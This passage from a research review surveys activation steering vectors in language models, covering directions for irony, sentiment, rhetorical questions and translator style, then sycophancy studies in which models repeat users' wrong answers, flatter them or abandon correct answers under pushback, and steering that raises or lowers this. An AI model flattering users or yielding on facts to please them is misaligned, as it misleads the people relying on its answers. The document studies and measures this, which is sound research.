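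To find out what the languages have in common, Liu and colleagues split each direction v into a shared part and a remainder. They averaged the directions for the same figure of speech from all the other languages and scaled the result to length 1 to get the shared mean m. They then removed the component of v along m and scaled the residual r to length 1 as well, so that a weak effect from r couldn't be due to a short vector. For example, if v = (0.8, 0.6) and m = (1, 0), the residual is (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling.

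The shared mean did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of the 24 model-language averages. The residual did worse than the language's own direction in all 24. For irony in Qwen3-32B, the contrast is stark. The table gives the change in the irony rate, in percentage points:

| Language | Own direction | Shared mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +10.4 | +30.8 | −0.4 |
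| Chinese | +1.8 | +6.8 | −0.8 |
| Bengali | +22.8 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | +12.4 | +23.8 | −0.4 |
| Italian | +17.0 | +25.8 | 0.0 |
| German | +29.4 | +28.6 | +2.8 |

In English, a direction built without any English text produced three times the gain of the direction built from English text alone. A plausible reason is that each language's data came from a different collection with its own quirks, and averaging across languages shrinks quirks that point in unrelated directions. Bengali is the exception, since neither the direction built from Bengali alone nor the one built without it comes close to the effect of the direction built from all the languages.

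The results for metaphor are less clear-cut. The residual still raised Qwen3-8B's metaphor rate by 48 points in Italian, so the language-specific parts sometimes have a large effect.

### What the shared part might be

The negative examples in this experiment are image captions in every language, and averaging across languages does not remove a confound that all the languages share. The English irony examples are tweets, which Zeng and Li note were collected by searching for hashtags and include situational irony. The direction therefore reflects the difference between captions and tweets as well as the difference between literal and ironic text, and a direction away from captions could be much the same in English and Chinese.

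Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the captions with literal texts from the same collections as the figurative ones. They compared both kinds of direction on 100 Wikipedia sentences per language, steering each language with its own direction. In Qwen3-8B, the average gain for irony rose from 2.3 to 13.5 percentage points. Metaphor went from a gain of 5.8 points to a loss of 1.8, and sarcasm gained 0.3 points with both kinds of direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, both directions had little effect on irony.

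The improvement for irony makes sense if the caption-based direction was partly about genre. All the directions have the same length, so the more of that length genre takes up, the less is left for irony, and matching the genre leaves more. The result for metaphor is more of a problem because it suggests, though not conclusively, that some of the earlier gain came from moving away from the style of captions. When Liu and colleagues transferred similar directions between languages and went back to captions as prompts, metaphor rose from 33.7% to 65.3%, but irony rose only from 1.0% to 3.9%, and none of the 12 comparisons for sarcasm showed a gain.

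Another control asked whether the direction has to come from the right figure at all. For English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions for the *other* figures, so that a vector built from idiom, metaphor and sarcasm steered towards irony, for example. They compared it with the shared mean for the intended figure:

| Directions used | Average rate of the intended figure |
|---|---|
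| None | 16.1% |
| Same figure, other languages | 25.3% |
| Other figures, other languages | 22.8% |

The wrong figures of speech thus gave about 73% of the gain from the right one. The right figure did about 5 points better in both Qwen models, but had practically no advantage in Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Some overlap is legitimate, because sarcasm often works through irony and all four figures depart from literal meaning. But the same result would follow if every direction mainly pointed from plain captions to livelier prose.

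For metaphor, Liu and colleagues also had a model write pairs with the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." Directions from 50 such pairs raised Qwen3-8B's English metaphor rate from 30% to 76%, compared with 66% for the caption-based direction. This is good evidence that a metaphor direction does not depend on genre or topic. They did not try this for irony, which would need something like the four weather texts.

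Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions can reflect genre, register, wording and meaning as well as the intended figure of speech. A vector computed from ironic texts makes some models write ironically more often than a random vector does, including in other languages. The genre-matched test in Qwen3-8B is the best evidence that irony itself contributes, but it covers only one model and 100 prompts per language, and ironic tweets can differ from literal tweets in their exclamation marks and words of praise. This evidence is too weak to justify calling the vector "the irony direction", and there is little evidence for a sarcasm direction.

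### Sentiment and emotion

Earlier work on tone had a similar problem to the one with the captions. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) computed style vectors from ordinary labelled texts, taking the average activation for one style minus the average for all the other styles in the set. The texts were restaurant reviews labelled by sentiment, Reddit comments labelled with six emotions, and lines of Shakespeare with modern versions. They used the vectors to steer Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model.

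The vectors worked on questions that leave room for tone, such as a request to describe an artwork, and had almost no effect on factual ones, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. As with the captions, the prompt limits how much of a style can show.

The vector for positive sentiment also made the model write about food. When asked what a typical family's day was like in 1980, the steered model described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner, because the positive examples were restaurant reviews. The negative examples were restaurant reviews too, so food as a topic should have cancelled out, but only the positive examples praised food. The Shakespeare vector had a similar side effect, turning a definition of happiness into one about the soul and the Lord, even though its positive and negative examples were translations of each other.

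Konen's group later tested whether readers notice such changes. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated texts from a Llama 3 model that was steered towards six emotions at different strengths. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Joy, sadness and anger rose less. Surprise did not rise, and the raters hardly agreed about it. Above a steering strength of about 0.15, the texts became harder to understand.

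Readers also noticed unintended emotions. For example, steering towards anger raised their ratings of disgust and sadness. An automatic emotion classifier also gave higher scores for disgust, but its scores for the other emotions generally stayed level or fell. This may be partly because its probabilities must sum to 1, so a higher score for one emotion leaves less for the rest, whereas readers could rate each emotion separately. A judge that scores only the intended trait, as in the irony experiments, would miss these side effects.

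### Rhetorical questions

Rhetorical questions, like ironic remarks, can use the same words as sincere ones. "Do you really believe that?" may be a request for information or an expression of doubt. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, computed directions for rhetorical questions from two datasets, one of Twitter questions with the preceding tweet and one of paragraphs from Reddit. In each dataset, the negative examples came from the same site as the positive ones and also contained questions, but these were asked to get information.

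Steering made Qwen3-32B's questions more rhetorical. The researchers gave the model a tweet and asked for one short follow-up question, which GPT-5.1 scored from 1 (informational) to 10 (rhetorical). Scores rose with steering strength and reached about 7 at the best layers. The task suits this trait because the model has to ask a question anyway.

Yet the two datasets produced different directions. Each direction separated rhetorical from informational questions in the other dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but the cosine similarity between the two directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. The questions ranked as most rhetorical also differed. Yao and colleagues took the top fifth of the examples under each direction and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was often below 0.2, compared with about 0.11 for two random rankings.

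The top-ranked Reddit paragraphs partly explain the disagreement. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments that use questions to introduce each step, as when a writer asks what human self-admiration accomplishes and answers "Nothing". The Twitter direction gave high scores to short, punchy questions such as "Wait, what?" Its second-ranked paragraph, about a claim to visitation rights, contained genuine requests for clarification that annotators had labelled as informational. The top 1% of paragraphs averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction.

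As with Braun's prompt formats, a direction can work well without being the only one for its trait. Irony has at least as many varieties as there were formats, and a direction extracted from sarcastic tweets may not match one extracted from ironic essays.

### A translator's style

Two translations of the same novel make unusually well-matched pairs, because both translators have to express the same content. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used novels in seven languages, each with two professional translations into English. They tried to make a model translate in the style of one of the two translators, using 20 example paragraphs. To compute the mean difference, they used that translator's versions as positive examples and the model's own translations of the same paragraphs as negative ones.

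A separate classifier, which identified the source of a translation with 86% accuracy on average, scored the results. Its probability for either human translator measures how human the text seems, and its probability for the chosen translator measures the personal style:

| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Either human translator | The chosen translator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 0.24 | 0.08 |
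| Written description of the style | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Mean difference | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Steering with the mean difference did slightly better than putting the examples in the prompt, and clearly better than describing the style, but on the two Gemma 2 models the examples in the prompt did better than steering. On the 2B model, the examples scored 0.24 for the chosen translator and the mean difference scored 0.22. On the 9B model, the scores were 0.31 and 0.24. Steering looks more competitive here than in the *AXBENCH* comparison, perhaps because a translator's habits are hard to put into words.

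The table also shows a confound that close matching did not remove. Both translators are human, but the model wrote the negative examples, so the direction contains whatever distinguishes human translations from the model's. The mean difference achieved 0.55, of which 0.19 went to the wrong translator. Using the other translator's paragraphs as negative examples would cancel what the two translators have in common, much as literal tweets are a better contrast for ironic tweets than captions are.

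The classifier could also give high scores to bad text. When Scalena and colleagues raised the strength of the sparse autoencoder method far above its useful range on Gemma 2 2B, the score for human style approached 100% in some languages, although most of the output was nonsense.

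## Approval, agreement and praise

Approval is easier to recognise than irony, but the word covers several behaviours. A direction built from approving and disapproving replies can contain any mixture of these behaviours.

### What approval can mean

A language model can approve in at least four ways:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a claim | "Yes, the Earth is round." |
| Praising a person | "What a brilliant question." |
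| Consenting to a request | "Yes, I'll send the email." |
| Seeking the user's approval | "You're right, 18 − 12 is 5," from a model that otherwise answers 6 |

Approval, agreement and praise can occur separately. A model can agree that a lock is easy to pick but refuse to explain how, or praise a student's effort but reject the answer. In the corrigibility question about slang, a model could consent to the change without endorsing the idea.

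A careless contrastive pair combines several meanings:

- Approving: "You're right, and what a clever plan. Yes, I'll help."
- Disapproving: "You're wrong, and what a careless plan. No, I won't help."

Suppose an activation has one number each for endorsement, praise and consent. The approving reply is (1, 1, 1) and the disapproving one is (−1, −1, −1), so the direction, their difference, is (2, 2, 2). "You're right, but I won't help" is (1, 0, −1) and "A clever plan, but you're wrong" is (−1, 1, 0). Both have zero projection onto the direction, as does a reply with no approval or disapproval at all. Adding the vector raises all three numbers, so someone who uses it to get kinder feedback also makes the model more willing to carry out requests.

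Pairs that change one thing at a time can isolate praise, for example by adding a compliment to an otherwise identical answer. Seeking the user's approval is harder to isolate because a single reply doesn't reveal it. A truthful model and a model that always agrees give the same answer to a user who believes that the Earth is round. Researchers who study sycophancy therefore vary what the user believes, or have the user object to a correct answer.

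### An early sycophancy vector

The sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues covers only agreement. They built it from multiple-choice questions about politics and language research in which the user first states an opinion. Most of the questions have no correct answer. The positive answer in each pair matches the user's opinion, and the pairs contain no praise.

On 50 test questions, this vector hardly changed the answers of Llama 2 13B Chat. The average probability of the matching answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 after subtracting the vector and 0.60 after adding it. Adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise. For corrigibility, the corresponding probabilities were 0.57, 0.45 and 0.83.

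The vector had a clearer effect on the 7B model's free answers to new questions, which the researchers wrote by hand. On a scale that went up to 10, GPT-4 rated the answers' sycophancy at an average of 0.58 without steering, 0.26 after subtracting the vector and 1.26 after adding it, so even the steered answers were mostly not sycophantic. At twice the strength, though, the model told a user who wanted to eat only dessert that this was "a great idea".

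### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreement and praise have different directions. They sorted replies by whether the model repeats the user's answer and whether that answer is correct:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's answer | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
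| Gives a different answer | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If the user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies "I think 18 − 12 = 5", the reply is sycophantic agreement. If the user gives the correct answer, 6, and the model repeats it, the agreement is genuine. The researchers built nine datasets this way, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple claims about cities, Spanish words, sizes and similar topics.

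A model may repeat a user's wrong answer because it can't answer the question correctly on its own. To exclude such cases, the researchers asked each question without a user's opinion. They kept a question only if the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best, including when they rephrased the question, and the model gave that answer in more than 80% of 50 samples. They also required the model's overall uncertainty to be low.

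They varied praise independently by putting a compliment such as "You are brilliant" before the answer in some replies. To make the praise clearly insincere, they had the user claim to be a mathematics professor and then complimented the user for subtracting 12 from 18. Some replies without praise contained similar wording, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the direction would not merely reflect whether a reply included a remark about the user.

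For each behaviour, the researchers computed the mean difference between replies with it and replies without it, at the token that ends the reply. They then compared the main direction for each behaviour across the nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between sycophantic and genuine agreement changed with depth:

| Layer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | about 0.99 |
| 20 | about 0.6 |
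| 25 | about 0.07 |

From layer 35, the two directions became moderately similar again. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same overall pattern. In the early layers, then, the two agreement directions reflect only whether the reply agrees with the user, and the difference between the two kinds of agreement appears later.

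### How selectively each one can be steered

Vennemeyer and colleagues next added or subtracted each direction and measured all three behaviours. They divided the change in the intended behaviour by the largest change in either of the others, then averaged this ratio over the layers:

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
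| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

In Qwen3-30B, for example, the sycophancy direction changed sycophantic agreement about 23 times as much as it changed anything else. Steering stayed selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from the vector.

These ratios partly reflect how the model behaved before steering. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. Adding a vector for agreement in general would raise sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Similarly, subtracting the genuine-agreement vector could not push sycophantic agreement below zero. The test could therefore miss the overlap it was meant to detect. The praise measure was also narrow, since the model only had to complete the phrase "you are" with an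 adjective.

A test on TruthfulQA questions with a user's suggestion avoids most of this problem. Qwen3-30B initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of cases and with true claims in about 6%. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points respectively, and adding it raised them by 2.9 and 0.1 points. Vennemeyer and colleagues give the selectivity as 25.7, but there was far less genuine agreement to lose. Relative to the starting rates, subtraction removed about 9% of the sycophantic agreement and 3% of the genuine agreement, a ratio of roughly three to one. By this measure, the vector was still selective, but much less so, and its overall effect was small.

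### A direction that lowers both kinds of agreement

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found a less selective direction. He asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, told it an opinion, and asked whether it agreed, yes or no. He tested two opposing opinions on each of 25 topics, which ranged from matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, to settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

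Testing whether a model agrees with both sides of a question distinguishes sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the reverse, which suggests a preference. On seven topics it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Five of these were purely matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee.

Buchan computed the average activation before "no" answers minus the average before "yes" answers, pooling all the training topics. He read the last token before the reply, at layer 8 of 32, and added twice this vector while the model answered:

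| Statements | Agreement before steering | Average relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the sycophantic topics | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| True side of the settled facts | 95.7% | 14.3% |

The vector also made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round. An evaluation that used only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The 14.3% figure is the lowest of Buchan's estimates. Elsewhere he reports a 20% reduction for true statements. In a separate comparison of strengths, the model agreed with 72% of true statements at this setting.

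To predict which topics would respond most to steering, Buchan measured how often the model agreed with each side of a topic and took the lower rate. For example, rates of 90% and 5% give a measure of 0.05. This measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the steering effect across the 25 topics. On 12 new topics, predictions based on the original 25 had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual effect. Some of this correlation may be arithmetic, because a model that already rejects one side has less agreement to lose. The prediction was much too high for the ethics of zoos, where the model agreed with the two sides 73% and 87% of the time, but steering had an effect of 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

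Removing the instruction to act as a friend reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5% before any steering. Adding the vector at half the earlier strength then reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a reduction of only 3% under the friendly prompt. The friendly prompt therefore produced the sycophancy, but it also seemed to make agreement with true statements less sensitive to the vector.

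Buchan also compared the activations behind the two kinds of "yes". For each kind, he found the main directions along which the activations varied. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.15, where 1 means identical. When he split the same activations at random, the similarity was 0.32. He concludes that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. Yet the steering vector projected almost equally onto both sets, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97.

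The low similarity offered as evidence for separate representations could reflect topic instead of the kind of agreement. The sycophantic answers are about subjects such as pets and drinks, the factual ones are about subjects such as vaccines and the moon landing, and a random split mixes these subjects. Comparing other ways of dividing the data by topic would test this explanation.

### How both results can hold

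Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for two kinds of agreement, while Buchan's vector lowered both. A small example shows how the same model could produce both results. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and the second is 1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false:

- Genuine agreement: (1, 1)
- Sycophantic agreement: (1, −1)
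- Correct disagreement: (−1, 1)
- Incorrect disagreement: (−1, −1)

Subtracting the average of the other three groups from sycophantic agreement gives a direction along (1, −1), and doing the same for genuine agreement gives one along (1, 1). These two directions are perpendicular, much like those at layer 25. In an early layer that has not yet computed whether the reply is true, the second number would be 0 in every group and the two directions would be identical. If truth had half the effect of agreement, their cosine similarity would be 0.6, as at layer 20.

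Buchan pooled both kinds of agreement, which cancels the second number. Disagreement minus agreement is then (−2, 0), which lowers both kinds equally. The vector (1, −1) pushes towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes favour repeating the user's claim when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement changes little.

This means selective steering doesn't require a separate feature for sycophancy, and would work in a model that represents only agreement and truth. This also means the choice of negative examples can determine whether a vector is selective.

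The experiments differ in other ways that may matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activation after the reply, when the text already contains a true or false answer, while Buchan read it before the reply. Layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through Buchan's model. Most of his sycophantic topics were matters of taste, where agreeing with the user was not false.

The example does not explain why Buchan's vector affected opinions so much more than facts. Buchan suggests that the difference arises while the model generates its reply, or that individual parts of a layer contain a distinction that is hard to see in the residual stream. A simpler possibility is that the model was more certain about the facts than its answers showed. A model that says "yes" in all 20 trials might give "yes" a probability of 97% or 99.999%, and changing its answer would take much stronger steering in the second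 case.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Models may also have different directions for giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the two in conversations where the assistant first corrects a false claim (the factual set) or answers a strong opinion with a more neutral view (the opinion set). The user then objects with something like "That's plain wrong", and the model either gives in or holds its position.

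The researchers collected 500 examples of each outcome for each set and model, balanced their average length, and read the activation at the end of the final reply. They trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on both. The table gives the AUROC:

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
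| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The mean-difference vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering with one vector also affected the other behaviour more in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, the opinion vector changed the rate of giving in on facts by up to 64 percentage points, nearly as much as the factual vector did (68). In Llama, the factual vector changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector.

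Llama benefited from separate vectors. With a single combined vector, the lowest rates Baez and colleagues reached without making too many replies unclear were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With both vectors at separately chosen strengths, the rates were 9% and 7%. This comparison somewhat favours the two vectors, because two adjustable strengths offer more settings to choose from.

Stock phrases may explain much of the similarity in Gemma. When the model gave in, it wrote phrases like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" about a river and "You're right to push back" about museums. A classifier that used only the words of the replies had an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions in Gemma, at most 0.03 below the probe. In Llama, where the two kinds seem more distinct, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.84. Probes applied to finished replies may partly detect how the model apologises.

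### Looking before the answer

Reading the activation before the second answer avoids this problem. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They objected to each trivia answer in four ways, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming expertise. Both models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in a little over 40% of cases. Aamir and Bin Adil then compared, for the same question, cases where the model gave in with cases where it didn't.

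The direction performed much worse on questions left out of its calculation. In a first sample of 52 replies from Qwen, its AUROC was 0.81 on the replies used to calculate it and 0.53 on the left-out questions. With the full sample, the AUROC on left-out questions was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, where it had been 0.71 on the replies used in the calculation. The same method perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so it could find a direction when the difference was large.

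Buchan's pooled direction did better when measured before the answer, with an AUROC of 0.81 on topics he had left out. His model was larger, but his task was also easier. Agreement varied greatly between his topics, so a direction could score well just by recognising the kind of statement. Aamir and Bin Adil ruled this out by comparing replies to the same question. Their result covers only very small models and one token position, so it remains unclear whether giving in is determined before the reply begins in larger models.

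### Attention heads

The residual stream may also be the wrong place to intervene. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work separately. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes on individual heads, on the feed-forward parts and on the residual stream. They then used the probes' directions to steer two models away from changing correct answers when a user objects. The table gives the share of correct first answers that became wrong:

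| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked in both Gemma and Llama. During the second answer, these heads gave unusually high attention to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Steering with the residual-stream probe's direction achieved nothing in Gemma, although the probe was up to 99.6% accurate. In Llama, it did no better than steering the heads with random vectors.

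The steered replies also show that an apology and a change of answer are separate behaviours. In one example, a user doubts Gemma's correct answer that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. The steered model still writes "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", then repeats the correct answer. A measure based on a direction for approving language would classify this reply as giving in.

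Two other researchers locate the mechanism behind sycophancy in different parts of the model. Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that in twelve models a small set of attention heads signals that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement alone and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge but no longer used it to disagree with the user. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces sycophancy to a single feed-forward weight matrix in ten of eleven models. Both could be right if that matrix processes information from the heads, but they suggest different targets for intervention.

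### Reducing sycophancy with unrelated vectors

Vectors that have little to do with approval can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used existing vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. Each was the difference between a model playing the role and the same model acting as its usual assistant. The paper compared them with a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 multiple-choice pairs, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion.

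On average, the role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Their cosine similarities with the sycophancy vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. The fact that a vector reduces sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that it represents sycophancy, since a very different vector can do the same.

In Qwen, some of the effect would have come from any disturbance to the model. Ten random vectors of the same length also reduced the preference for the user's answer on average, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. In Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect, and the gap was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations. The roles' names were also poor predictors of what their vectors did. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. The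 Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it in Gemma when Kelkar and colleagues added them, but in Qwen when they subtracted them.

Unlike Buchan's vector, the Skeptic and Judge vectors did not make Qwen reject facts in a test of eight true and eight false claims. It still gave the correct fact in response to all of them, but a test this small could easily miss a loss of the size Buchan found.

### Does the model seek approval?

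The word "sycophancy" suggests that the model wants the user's approval. If vectors for positive emotions also contain approval-seeking, this could explain why they make models more sycophantic. Researchers tested this idea in 2026 on Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. They computed vectors from short stories about happy, loving and proud characters, and from stories about characters who seek approval or try to please people.

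The approval-seeking vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with positive emotion. Adding it raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from 17% to 62% in Gemma. After the researchers removed its component along positive emotion, it no longer raised sycophancy, and the rate in Qwen was about 18%. The positive-emotion vector still raised sycophancy after they removed its approval-seeking component.

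This is evidence against approval-seeking as the explanation, but a story about someone who wants approval may not activate whatever makes a model defer to its user. Also, if pleasure at being liked is part of approval-seeking, removing positive emotion removes some of the trait too.

Another explanation based on approval is that models learn sycophancy when developers train them on people's choices between replies, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions from before this preference training already had at least 92% of their later score. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

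Yang and colleagues also built a sycophancy direction for each model from 450 multiple-choice pairs and projected the training data onto it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the earlier stage, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence, not proof, that those datasets cause sycophancy. The pairs contrast agreement and disagreement with a user's opinion, so a dataset of replies that rightly agree with the user could also score highly.

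## Whether a direction works in other contexts

People usually extract a direction from one set of prompts and then apply it to new questions of the same kind, to the same questions under a different instruction or layout, or to a different task, such as writing an email instead of choosing between two answers. A direction that works after one of these changes can fail after another. Most evidence on new questions and new instructions comes from multiple-choice tests of a model's opinions and goals, while most evidence on tone comes from applying a direction to a different task.

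### New questions of the same kind

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined steering's effect on individual inputs as well as its average effect. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with 40 multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as politics, religion, sycophancy and willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they computed the mean difference at the answer letter, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, and tested it on held-out questions.

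They measured behaviour as the logit of the positive answer minus the logit of the negative one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. If the average logit difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5.

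The slopes of individual inputs varied widely in every dataset. Some inputs had negative slopes and were therefore anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Where steering worked well, as in a dataset about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals, the slopes often formed one broad cluster. In some other datasets, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, they formed two clusters, so the average slope didn't describe either cluster.

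A badly chosen layer doesn't explain these failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and got the same layer for almost all of them.

### Why balanced pairs still favour a letter

To find out why steering worked better on some questions than on others, Tan and colleagues split the questions by which letter marked the positive answer. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they also split them by which word was positive. Every arrangement was equally common in the training pairs, yet steering worked better for some than for others. The letter that was easier to steer towards varied by dataset, with B easier for neutral changes of goal and A easier for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". These splits explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets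 but little in others.

This may seem to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the difference between the letters cancelled if A was the positive answer in half the pairs. But balancing removes only the letters' own contribution to the vector. The vector that remains still passes through all the later layers, and nothing forces it to affect the scores of A and B equally. Suppose that adding it raises the positive answer's logit by 1 relative to the negative answer's, and also raises A's logit by 1.5 relative to B's. The total effect on the intended answer is then:

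- 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 if the intended answer is A
- 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if the intended answer is B

The vector looks useful because its average effect is 1, but it shifts half of the questions in the wrong direction. This split would also produce two clusters of slopes.

Many models favour one letter before any steering. A researcher can compensate by adding a constant to the other letter's score, but this doesn't help either, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results would give a slope of 1 in the example, but that corrects the measurement without changing the vector.

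Because of the preference for "Yes", an approval vector tested only on questions like "Should I keep it?", where "yes" is the approving answer, could look better than it would on "Should I drop it?", where the approving answer is "no".

### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues next changed the prompts around the questions. For each dataset they wrote one instruction that encourages the behaviour and one that discourages it. For sycophancy these were "You are a sycophant" and "You are not a sycophant". They put the instruction either in the system prompt or in front of the question. They then extracted a vector under one prompt and applied it under another. In the hardest cases the two prompts gave opposite instructions.

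A vector can have little effect under a new prompt either because it transfers poorly or because no vector of this kind has much effect there. To distinguish these explanations, Tan and colleagues extracted a second vector under the new prompt, scaled both vectors to the same length so that a longer one would not have an advantage, and divided the first vector's slope by the second's. They call this ratio relative steerability. For example, if a vector from ordinary prompts has a slope of 0.9 under "You are a sycophant", and a vector extracted under that instruction has a slope of 1.2, the relative steerability is 0.75.

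Datasets that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the changed prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation measures only the order of the datasets, so it would be exactly 1 even if every dataset's steerability fell by half. Average steerability did fall under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The correlation between relative steerability and the gap in unsteered behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Though weak, this relationship is inconvenient because people usually steer to get behaviour the model does not already show. An approval vector extracted from neutral conversations might be least effective when the system prompt tells the model to be a harsh critic.

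Datasets that worked well for steering one model also tended to work well for the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. How well steering works therefore depends a lot on the behaviour and the questions, not only on the model.

### Changed layouts

In the comparison of seven prompt formats mentioned earlier, Braun varied the training prompts for 36 behaviours and kept the test prompts fixed. Each format uses at least one of three ingredients: an answer already filled in at the end, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five example questions with answers.

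All seven formats moved the average answer in the right direction, but with each format, 29% to 43% of the test questions were anti-steerable, meaning their answers moved in the wrong direction. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Datasets that were difficult to steer with one format were usually difficult with the others, and many correlations between formats were above 0.8.

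The vectors' effects matched much less closely on individual questions. The effects of the vector built from five examples were negatively correlated with those of many other vectors. Changing the format therefore seems to change which questions fail more than how many. Braun cautions that his test layout may favour vectors built with appended answer letters, because earlier work had paired that layout with that format.

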